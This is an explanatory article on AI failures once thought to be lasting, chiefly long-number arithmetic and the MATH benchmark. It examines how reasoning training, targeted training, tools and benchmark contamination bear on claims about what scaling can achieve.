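# The track record of AI failures thought to be lasting and later overcome by scaling

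## What it means to call an AI failure lasting

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and they do some hard tasks well but fail at tasks that look easy. Researchers and critics have recorded these failures for years, and have often argued that a particular failure would last because it came from the way people build the models. Some of these failures later shrank or vanished, while others have persisted.

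A *persistent failure* is an error that successive models made on a defined task and that someone expected later models to make too. A *fundamental-limit claim* is a published statement that a failure follows from the method, so scaling up the method will not remove it. Such claims are hard to assess partly because the method has changed several times since people began making them.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

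Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, chunks of often several letters or digits. The model treats each token as one unit, not as separate letters. It passes the whole sequence through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the layers. Most leading models use the transformer, a 2017 design in which a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on the most relevant parts of the text so far.

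The model gets its abilities from training. In *pretraining*, developers show it billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it predicts the examples better. Until about 2023, most progress came from pretraining larger models on more data.

Around 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models do better when they write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early result in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the math word problems in GSM8K when it wrote out steps, and 5.2% after being trained to answer without them. The usual explanation is that a model can do only as many computations in sequence in one pass as it has layers, and each written step gives it another pass that builds on the last. In the formal version in *Chain of Thought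 Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of serial computations a model can do grows with the number of steps it writes.

Early chains of thought imitated human worked examples. From late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and then the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, developers began training models to produce them by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good outputs. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes the recipe for R1 as taking the existing model, setting it many hard problems, and, when it gets one right, training it to do more of whatever it just did. The resulting *reasoning model* writes long chains of thought unprompted. This moves computation from training to answering. The computation used while answering, called *inference compute*, can be large. Carlini notes that o3, a successor to o1, solved abstract grid puzzles from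 the ARC-AGI test only at great expense.

*Tool use*, common in products since about 2023, lets a model call outside programs. The model writes a request, and the software around it, the *harness*, runs the calculator or the code and pastes the result back into the text. A model with a code interpreter can multiply two long numbers by writing one line of code.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

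The weakest claim is "current models fail this". It concerns particular models at a particular date, and a success by next year's model leaves it true. What refutes it is a better test of the same models: someone gives them a clearer prompt, more room to answer or a corrected answer key, and they pass. (Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*.)

Researchers often keep repeating such claims after better models have replaced the ones tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, examined ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model newer than summer 2019. Half looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. He also traced citations of a 2017 result, in which small automatic additions to a text fooled the reading-comprehension systems of the day. Later papers cited it as a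 fact about deep learning in general, although those systems predated pretraining and models from 2019 had already halved the error rate. Bowman recommends that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether someone built the test to trick that model or one like it. The last point matters because a model will score zero on a test made up only of questions it got wrong, however able it is.

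A stronger claim is "the trend shows that larger models will fail it too". Supporting it requires testing models of several sizes and fitting a line to their scores. A larger model in the same series would refute the claim by passing. If the later model is larger and was also trained differently, its success shows that the failure was avoidable but doesn't test the forecast about size. This is the more common situation, since developers rarely change one thing at a time. A flat line can also mislead. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found models that scored no better than guessing but gained by double digits after a modest amount of practice on the type of task, so their initial scores were little guide to what they could learn.

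The strongest claim is "a model of this kind cannot do it". A single success refutes it if the successful system is still of that kind, and arguments tend to be about whether it is. The mathematics of transformers shows why. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside a class of problems called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input grows. Mathematicians believe but have not proved that many step-by-step problems lie outside this class. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a model with a fixed number of layers would need its width to grow impossibly fast with the input to solve such problems. But if the number of layers grows slowly, with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can decide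 whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another.

A long enough chain of thought also removes the limit. If the chain can be any length, a transformer can in principle simulate any computer program. So a proof about a model that must answer at once can be correct and still not apply to the same model when it can write out intermediate steps. Only tests can show whether training will teach a model to use those steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that proofs of what the steps make possible do not show this.

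Some arguments about what AI cannot do in principle do not predict any test result, so no score can support or refute them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition but points out that it does not predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions. Other authors cited it as though it did.

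Carlini responds by asking people who believe in a limit to name in advance a result that would make them say they were wrong. He had such a limit in mind himself: around 2021 he thought that training on next-token prediction could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He writes that towers and balloons cannot reach the moon because of known physical laws, and that nobody has found a comparable law for language models. This is a fair point about the quality of the evidence, but it does not show that no limit exists, and Carlini doesn't say it does. He still expected something fundamental to get in the way, though he admitted that he had no idea what. Even if models have passed several predicted limits, they may not pass the next one.

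### When a failure counts as fallen

A failure has *fallen* once a model reaches human level, or the original pass mark, on the test used to support the claim that the failure was lasting. Keeping to that test prevents either side from choosing a more favorable one afterwards.

The rule has drawbacks, because the original test may contain errors, its questions may have leaked, and "human level" depends on which people took the test. A system can also overcome a failure without refuting the claim about it. For example, a model that multiplies correctly with a calculator doesn't refute the claim that a language model alone cannot do long multiplication.

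The same five questions therefore apply to every case: who claimed what, on which test, when the failure was overcome, how, and what remains of it. The first two answers show which of the three claims someone made. The date is usually easy to find, but establishing how the failure was overcome and what remains of it takes more care.

### By what means: the trouble with "scaling"

People who followed these disputes often say that scaling overcame the failure. *Scaling* means using more computation, which developers can do in pretraining, in reinforcement learning or when the model answers. So a critic who wrote in 2022 that larger pretrained models would not fix some error may have been right, even if a reasoning model fixed it in 2025.

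The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when models are run, and less from model size alone. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less pretraining computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but made better through later training. Whether GPT-5 counts as "scaled up" depends on which computation one counts. Giving a model tools isn't scaling in any of these senses.

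Scores can also rise without the gain in ability that they seem to show. The best-known cause is *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Exact copies are fairly easy to search for, rewritten ones much less so. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions lifted a model of 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4. They use the word more broadly and distinguish five routes by which an answer can reach a model:

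1. The test item itself is in the training data.
2. The documents from which someone wrote the item are in it.
3. The item asks for a prediction, and the training data already contain the outcome.
4. The item is new, but the training data are full of items built on the same pattern.
5. The model finds the answer during the test, for instance on the web or in files left in the test environment.

Keeping the test secret blocks only the first route. They recommend checking for the fourth by changing names and numbers, or adding irrelevant clauses, and reporting the scores before and after. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, the model was probably relying on the pattern.

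*Targeted training*, or training on examples of a task the model has failed, is harder to judge because it breaks no rule. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied a broader version of it, any use of knowledge about the test tasks during training. They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by about 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematics. They then gave all 56 models the same extra training, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. When only older models received the extra training, a gap of about the original size reappeared.

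Most of the apparent general progress over two generations came from practice at the type of test, at least for these models and these two tests. A transformer that learned a task from targeted examples still refutes the claim that transformers cannot do it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether models have become better at neighbouring tasks that nobody trained them for.

A changed harness can have the same effect. Suppose that one test gives the model a bare question, and a later one lets it keep notes, check its answer and try again. The score may rise with no change in the model at all, and the way to find out is to put the old model in the new harness. That requires a record of what the harness was. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) asks for the model, prompts, tools, memory, answer checker, recovery rules and the point at which a human steps in. Few developers and testers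 publish as much. Angulo and colleagues had outside readers go through benchmark reports and related documents, and only 13% of them stated how much effort had gone into elicitation. (The readers often disagreed with each other on what to count, so the figure is rough.)

### What remains: one success or every success

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so "the model can do it" may mean that it did it once or that it does it every time. Two measures keep these apart. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set out a way to estimate the first from a larger batch of attempts, and *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the second. With n attempts, of which c succeeded, the estimates are

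$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, and k is 2. The ten attempts form 45 pairs. Both attempts succeed in 28 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Both fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

The gap widens quickly with k. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the same 8 successes out of 10 with k set to 8 and gets 100% for pass@8 and 2.2% for pass^8. It describes the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row are all well served. That is too low if the true success rate is 80% and the attempts are independent, since the chance is then 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The formula is right on average, but its result varies widely with so few attempts: nine successes out of ten would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. Pass^k needs many attempts,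 or an average over many tasks, to be reliable.

Which measure matters depends on whether someone can check the answer. A programmer with automatic tests can discard nine bad programs and keep the tenth, but a customer can't discard an attempt in which an agent cancelled their booking by mistake. Current models can score very differently on the two measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 tasks from business workflows, with 20 attempts at each. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, the highest share of any model tested, but succeeded on all 20 attempts (pass^20) for only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average single-attempt success, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%.

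## Arithmetic with long numbers

Arithmetic is convenient for testing claims about the limits of AI systems. A program can check every answer, a tester can make the problems harder one digit at a time, and a procedure that children learn at school solves all of them. A system that has learned the procedure should be able to use it on numbers it has never seen.

Early large models often failed at arithmetic with long numbers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown and colleagues showed the model a few solved problems and then asked for a new answer. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit additions and under 10% of five-digit ones. It scored 29% on two-digit multiplication. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters,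 got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time.

Accuracy improved with model size, so an optimist could expect a larger model to handle another digit or two. But accuracy also collapsed as the numbers got longer, which a sceptic could take as a sign that the models had not learned to carry, since a person who knows how to carry doesn't fail that way.

### What *Faith and Fate* tested

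Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) took the sceptical side in *Faith and Fate* and tested it on tasks that require many small steps in the right order. The tasks were long multiplication, logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two that are next to each other in the list.

To measure difficulty, they drew each problem as a *computation graph*, a network whose nodes are values and whose arrows lead from each value to the values computed from it. For 7 × 49, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. The school method multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, keeps the 3 and carries the 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to get 343. The graph's depth is the longest chain of steps from an input to the answer. Its average parallelism is the number of nodes divided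 by the depth, which roughly measures how many values the solver has to handle at once. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. With two four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4%, according to Quanta Magazine's January 2025 report *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. GPT-4's accuracy also fell as logic puzzles grew larger. It solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

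One possible explanation was that the models had seen too few long multiplications. Dziri and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. The largest problems were three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 then did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but got 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right.

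To test whether training on the method as well as the answers would help, the team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on *scratchpads*, which spelled out every step of the graph in words: multiply this digit by that one, write down the result, carry the rest, and add the partial products. This time the training problems went up to three digits by two. Accuracy was again close to perfect on those sizes, but the model still failed on larger ones. Putting worked scratchpads into GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy on most sizes, but accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew.

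Dziri and colleagues tried two more remedies. The first was much longer training, after which some networks that have memorised their training examples start to solve new ones as well, a phenomenon called grokking. They kept training GPT-3 for 420,000 steps on plain answers, which cost $50,000, and for 30,000 steps on scratchpads, which cost another $40,000. Neither run improved accuracy on larger problems. The second remedy was to change the tokenization, which they suspected was a problem because GPT-3 processes digits in chunks. They trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million problems with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit by three-digit products within the range of its training.

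Dziri and colleagues explained this as pattern matching. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can get both right without doing the multiplication. The models' partly correct answers showed this pattern. Sub-calculations for problems the models got right had also appeared in training far more often than those for problems they got wrong. When the scratchpad-trained model answered four-digit by two-digit problems correctly, its written working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time, which suggests that it had not obtained the answers from the working.

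The last finding is hard to reconcile with a model that follows the school method. The link with training frequency is weaker evidence, because sub-calculations that appear often may also be easier.

### The argument from accumulating errors

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument. Suppose a procedure needs *n* separate steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. If no wrong step can lead to the right answer, the chance of a right answer is

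$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, however small ε is.

The other version of the argument covers procedures in which each step works on the result of the last one. Here a model that has gone wrong may get back to a correct value, and Dziri and colleagues write *c* for the greatest chance of that at any step. If *sₙ* is the chance of being right after *n* steps, then

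$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c,$$

and in the long run *sₙ* cannot stay above *c*/(*c* + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, this ceiling is 9%. Dziri and colleagues took *c* to be much smaller than ε, because a model that calculates onward from a wrong number will reach the right one only by luck.

That is a reasonable assumption about a model that writes each step once and never checks it. If a model checks its work and repairs half of its mistakes at the next step, then *c* is 50% and the ceiling rises to 98%. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on a number that training can change. Dziri and colleagues also note that the result holds for any solver with a fixed error rate, including a person working by hand. They say that transformers can in principle express solutions to all the tasks they studied, so their claim was about what models are likely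 to do and was not a proof of impossibility.

GPT-4's scores also show that accumulated errors were only part of the problem. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, compared with 9 for three-digit numbers. If each product had carried the same risk of error, GPT-4's accuracy would have fallen from 59% on the three-digit problems to about 39% on the four-digit ones, but it fell to 4%. Its error rate per step must have been much higher on the longer numbers, so it can't simply have been using the school method with an occasional slip.

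Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers may have fundamental weaknesses in tasks of this kind. They wrote that generating text from left to right poses "a fundamental challenge that cannot be resolved by instructing the model" to work step by step. They recommended using transformers for tasks that need only a few steps or an approximate answer, or adding planning modules and methods that revise a draft. They acknowledged that their budget and limited access to GPT-4 had kept them from doing more. Training GPT-3 on every size up to five digits by five would have cost them about $12 million with plain answers and $700 million with scratchpads.

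The experiments established that the models of 2022 and 2023 failed. The conclusion was a stronger claim, that models of this kind would keep failing unless somebody changed more than their size or instructions.

### Theorems about composition

Around the same time, Binghui Peng, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for a proof. They studied composition, in which the answer to one question becomes the input to the next. Quanta Magazine gives the example of asking when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. A model has to find that the father was Nicolas Chopin, and then find his date of birth.

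They proved that a single-layer transformer cannot do the task if it has fewer parameters than the size of the domain, which is roughly the number of bits needed to represent the questions. Real models have dozens of layers, and the team's first argument about those relied on an unproven but widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. In December 2024, Peng and colleagues at Berkeley posted a proof for multilayer transformers that does not need the conjecture. Peng explained that a larger model can solve harder problems, but if the problems grow along with the model, it again cannot solve them.

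The theorems therefore imply that for any given transformer, some compositions are too large for it to compute. Like the TC⁰ results, they apply only to a model that must answer without writing intermediate steps. If the model can first write "Nicolas Chopin", it then only has to look up his date of birth, so the composition becomes a series of look-ups.

Quanta Magazine nevertheless concluded that a chain of thought only extends a model's "sophisticated pattern matching", and that any given system will always have some compositional task it cannot do. The second claim is true, but it also applies to a person with a finite amount of paper, and it gives no reason to expect failure at four digits rather than four thousand.

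The same report mentions work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who improved a transformer's addition without chain of thought. They gave the model extra information about the position of each digit and trained it to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without the extra information. The result did not cover multiplication and required special training, but it showed that a transformer can apply a procedure to numbers much longer than those it was trained on.

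### How multiplication fell

By 2025, reasoning models had greatly reduced the problem. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 500 multiplication problems. The factors were positive and negative decimals with magnitudes from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and up to 15 significant digits, though the sampling procedure in the appendix allows up to 17. An answer counted as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right.

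The researchers ran several models twice, once with the most reasoning the settings allowed and once with the least. The table shows the share of correct products, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets.

| Model | Most reasoning | Least reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% (8,749) | 14.2% (21) |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% (5,789) | 18.2% (22) |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63.6% (6,921) | 20.2% (12) |
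| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% (11,901) | 20.6% (101) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% (13,698) | 13.6% (22) |

GPT-5's low score is about what one would expect from a model that can solve only short problems. The appendix describes drawing the total number of digits in the two factors evenly between 2 and 34. If so, about 15% of the problems had six digits or fewer, and six digits is roughly the three-by-three size at which GPT-4 had started to fail.

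The 97.8% score came from problems that were typically about nine digits by nine, well beyond the five-by-five limit of the 2023 *Faith and Fate* test. None of these studies reran that test, and the score falls just short of the 100% that *Faith and Fate* had set as the standard for full mastery. But at least one model can now multiply numbers of the sizes on which the claim was based.

Larger pretraining can't explain the difference between GPT-5's two scores, because Kreitner and colleagues changed only a setting. GPT-5 could use computation while answering, and reinforcement learning had trained it to use that computation well. Both seem necessary. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more tokens per problem than GPT-5 but got less than a third as many right, while OpenAI's smaller open model GPT OSS 120B reached 87.2% with only 1,820 tokens.

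The obvious alternative explanation is that the models secretly used a calculator. The prompt forbade calculators, Python and every other external tool, in capital letters, but Kreitner and colleagues cannot see what happens on a company's servers, so they call their figures an upper bound. The visible parts of the reasoning looked like hand calculation, which counts against secret tool use. So does GPT-5's accuracy at full effort, which was only 46.8% on exponentiation and 34.4% on standard deviation, problems that a calculator would have made easy.

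If the scores are genuine, they refute the prediction that working step by step would not help, at least in the broad form Dziri and colleagues gave it. The narrower observation that models do badly when they have to give a long product at once still held. With little or no reasoning, no general-purpose model in the new test got more than 23.2% right. Kreitner and colleagues regard long reasoning as a crutch because writing thousands of tokens for one multiplication is wasteful, and a calculation with many multiplications would soon need too many tokens to be practical.

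Their own remedy shows that even the failure to answer at once isn't inherent in the transformer. They trained a very small model, with 117 million parameters, that read and wrote each number as a single token containing its 64-bit binary form. After training on problems ordered from easy to hard, it got 97.8% of products exactly right. Otherwise similar models got 78.4% when they read single digits and 29.0% when they read ordinary chunks of up to three digits.

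This experiment is a pure case of targeted training. It shows that a small transformer can learn to multiply numbers of up to about 15 digits without writing any steps. It doesn't show that the model could multiply longer numbers, because a 64-bit number has a fixed size.

### What remains: carries and columns

Google researchers have reported that leading models still fail at addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and the open model Gemma 3 on 100 random pairs of equally long numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked for each sum and added the instruction "Write just the answer." All the models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

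Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a *close carry* error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For example, it might give 39 as the sum of 10 and 19.

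Misalignment is related to how models split text into tokens, which also makes it hard for them to count letters. GPT-5 reads a long number in groups of three digits from the left, leaving one or two digits at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. It was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o group digits the same way, and they most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models, which read one digit at a time, most often shifted it by one place. Reading single digits did not solve the problem, since the models that do so made more misalignment errors overall.

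GPT-5 does far worse here than in the multiplication test, although addition is easier. Prompt wording can't be the main reason, because Kreitner and colleagues also told the models to return only the answer, without steps. But they varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before its visible answer, and it scored 98.4% on addition with the most reasoning (about 3,800 tokens per problem) and 76.6% with the least (21 tokens). Bie and colleagues don't state which reasoning setting they used for GPT-5. Errors that follow token boundaries would fit a low setting, where the model answers almost at once, but this is an inference.

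The 100-digit numbers are also about six times as long as the longest in the other test. Running GPT-5 at full reasoning on the same 100-digit sums would separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, *AI-rithmetic* is good evidence about GPT-5's quick answers but uncertain evidence about what it can do with time to reason.

When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python script and avoided most of the errors. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or miscopied the result.

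#### How far a small error rate goes

To describe the carry errors, Bie and colleagues used the same formula as *Faith and Fate*, which they call the LeCun model after a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a sum contains *n* close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole sum right with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. After choosing *p* to match each model's overall error rate, they compared the position of the first carry error with the formula's prediction. The two often matched closely, especially for Gemma 3. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

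Under this formula, a model with an error rate of 1% per carry gets 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its sums right when they have 50 close carries. At an error rate of 0.1%, it gets 95% right. Accuracy drops to one half after about 0.7/*p* carries, where *p* is the error rate per carry. That is 69 carries at 1% and 693 at 0.1%, so a tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model add numbers ten times as long with the same accuracy.

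A tester can therefore make any model with a constant error rate fail by choosing long enough numbers, so the failure tells us little about whether the model has reached a limit. It is more informative to measure *p* and check whether it keeps falling from one model to the next. Bie and colleagues thought scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem, since every model they tested made many mistakes on long sums, but they also found that bigger models generally did better. Because they compared models from different developers at a single point in time, their results can't show how *p* changes with size, let alone with more reasoning.

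#### Where the first error occurs

Average accuracy can hide errors on very easy problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) therefore proposed the *zero-error horizon*, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. To find it, one tests every problem in order of size until the first error, with the wording fixed and the model always choosing its most probable next token.

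GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 126, a total of 15,876 products, but failed on 127 × 82, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414. On other simple tasks it failed with much smaller inputs. It misjudged whether the five-character string 11000 contains an even number of ones and whether a string of 11 brackets was balanced.

For multiplication, GPT-5.2 had no tools and was prompted to reply with only the integer. Sato's description of the test doesn't give the reasoning setting, so the result probably reflects quick answers more than the best GPT-5.2 can do. He found that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length often made the same bracket error in the web interface, so extra reasoning doesn't remove every failure of this type. A horizon is also a sensitive measure, since one unlucky mistake on a small problem lowers it. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters,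 the horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the wording of the prompt.

Sato's tests of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models bear more directly on scaling, because they compare different sizes within one series. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, answered that 1 × 1 is 2 and had a multiplication horizon of 0. The horizon was 22 at 7 billion parameters, 33 at 32 billion and 42 at 72 billion. The last two models had the same accuracy, 98.6%, on all products up to 99 × 99, so the improvement in horizon between them did not show up in average accuracy.

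The pattern of errors also changed. The smallest model did better on products that appear more often in a large collection of web text, as one would expect if it had memorised them, but this link had almost vanished in the largest model. The share of wrong answers that missed by a round number from 10 to 100, as a slip in carrying would produce, rose from 58% to 90%. Sato interprets these changes as a shift from memory to method. The link with web text would have weakened anyway, because the largest model got almost everything right and left little variation to explain. The change in the size of the errors is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the pattern matching described in *Faith and Fate* fits small models better than large ones.

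#### Small models in 2026

Small models that can't write out their working still fail at multiplication much as earlier models did. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five open models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters 16,991 multiplication problems, with numbers of up to three digits by four digits. Each model could write at most ten tokens, enough for the answer and little else. The models got between 25.0% and 60.8% of the problems right. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit problems right, less than half of GPT-4's 2023 score.

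Its mistakes followed patterns. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Most errors in the highest places were off by one, as if from a missed carry. Its wrong answers differed from the true product by 1.1% on average. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, but the effect was much weaker in a smaller Qwen model and absent from the Llama and Gemma models they tested.

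Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for longer calculations. Their results are for small models that answer at once, so they don't show how well the large reasoning models of late 2026 do arithmetic. The newest frontier model in any of these arithmetic studies is a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2.

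## Tasks that larger models were predicted not to solve

Dziri and colleagues based their case on how models multiply numbers. Other researchers tested models of several sizes, found that scores barely rose with size or even fell, and concluded that still larger models would fail too. Such a prediction is fairly easy to check because the test already exists and someone usually builds a larger model within a year or two.

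### MATH and the line to 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions and set 5,000 of them aside as a test in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. Each problem has one final answer, in this case 7, which a program can check.

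People find the problems hard too. Six university students had an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand. A student who does not like mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

The models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the same extra training in mathematics. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. The team then assumed that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters *N*:

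$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10} N.$$

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy if accuracy kept rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters. The estimate can be reproduced from the GPT-2 scores. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 6.9%, as the number of parameters grew 15-fold, to 1.5 billion, which is a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10²⁶ is about 10³⁵.

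Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that if trends continued, bigger versions of the same models would not solve MATH, and that large gains would probably need "new algorithmic advancements". They did not say that a transformer could never solve it. Still, four models spanning a factor of 15 in size are a weak basis for extrapolating a trend by a further factor of 10²⁶.

In the same experiments, the extra training, on more than five million exercises, raised the smallest GPT-2 to about the level of a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not received it. But the largest GPT-2's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out its solutions step by step. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes derailed the later steps, and they expected written solutions to become useful once models made fewer mistakes.

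### What Minerva changed besides size

In June 2022, fifteen months after the MATH paper, Google researchers reported a score of 50.3% with Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). They built Minerva by training PaLM, Google's general language model, further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical content. They kept the formulas intact when they cleaned the pages.

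The way Minerva answered also changed. Its prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, so it wrote out its steps. For the best score, it answered each problem many times (64 for the largest version, 256 for the others), and its most common final answer was used. Readers can use the published scores to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of size.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
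|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Size alone did little, as PaLM gained 7.3 points from a 68-fold increase in parameters. A straight line through its smallest and largest versions reaches 40% between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ parameters, which is far fewer than 10³⁵ but still impractical. At 540 billion parameters, the mathematical training added 24.8 points and the vote another 16.7. The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva also passed 40%, although it was about a third the size of the GPT-3 model that had scored 5.2% in 2021.

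Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that adding parameters to the models of the day would not be enough. But their wording suggests larger advances than were needed, since Minerva was still a transformer that predicted the next token. Size also mattered more once models were trained on technical text. When each Minerva model gave one answer per problem, the largest scored 19.5 points higher than the smallest, even though it had trained on less than a sixth as much of that text.

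The model might have memorised answers to problems that had been on the web for years. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model answered most consistently, and found none of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and its accuracy did not clearly drop. The model sometimes reached the right answer by bad reasoning, but from a sample of solutions they estimated that this happened in about 8% of the correct answers.

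Models reached 40% on the MATH dataset, the mark used in the original extrapolation, in June 2022. They took longer to reach the gold medallist's score of 90%. The best score by 1 January 2025 was 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

### What the forecasters expected

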